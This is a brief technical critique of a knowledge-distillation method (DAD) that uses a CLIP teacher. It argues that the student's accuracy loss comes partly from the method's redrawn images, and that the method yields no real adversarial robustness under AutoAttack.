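Zhou and colleagues attribute a small student's drop in clean accuracy to the capacity gap between student and teacher. A ResNet-34 scored 66.5% on ImageNet without a teacher and 63.6% after DAD with CLIP ViT-L/14. But in their appendix, the same teacher raised the same student to 74.5% when it supplied soft labels on clean images alone. The gap was the same in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation, and DAD's redrawn images probably contributed to the loss.

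None of this made the students resistant to attack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, both the ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 trained with DAD scored 0.0% under AutoAttack, although the ResNet-50 had appeared to improve from 1.0% to 12.6% under PGD.

DAD lacks the part of adversarial training that produces this resistance. It attacks CLIP once, before the student starts training, so the extra images are not adapted to the student's weaknesses. The VQGAN then redraws each image, which removes much of the pixel pattern that made it adversarial. The resulting images are useful because they are varied, but at test time an attacker can use the student's gradients to find perturbations unlike anything in its training set.
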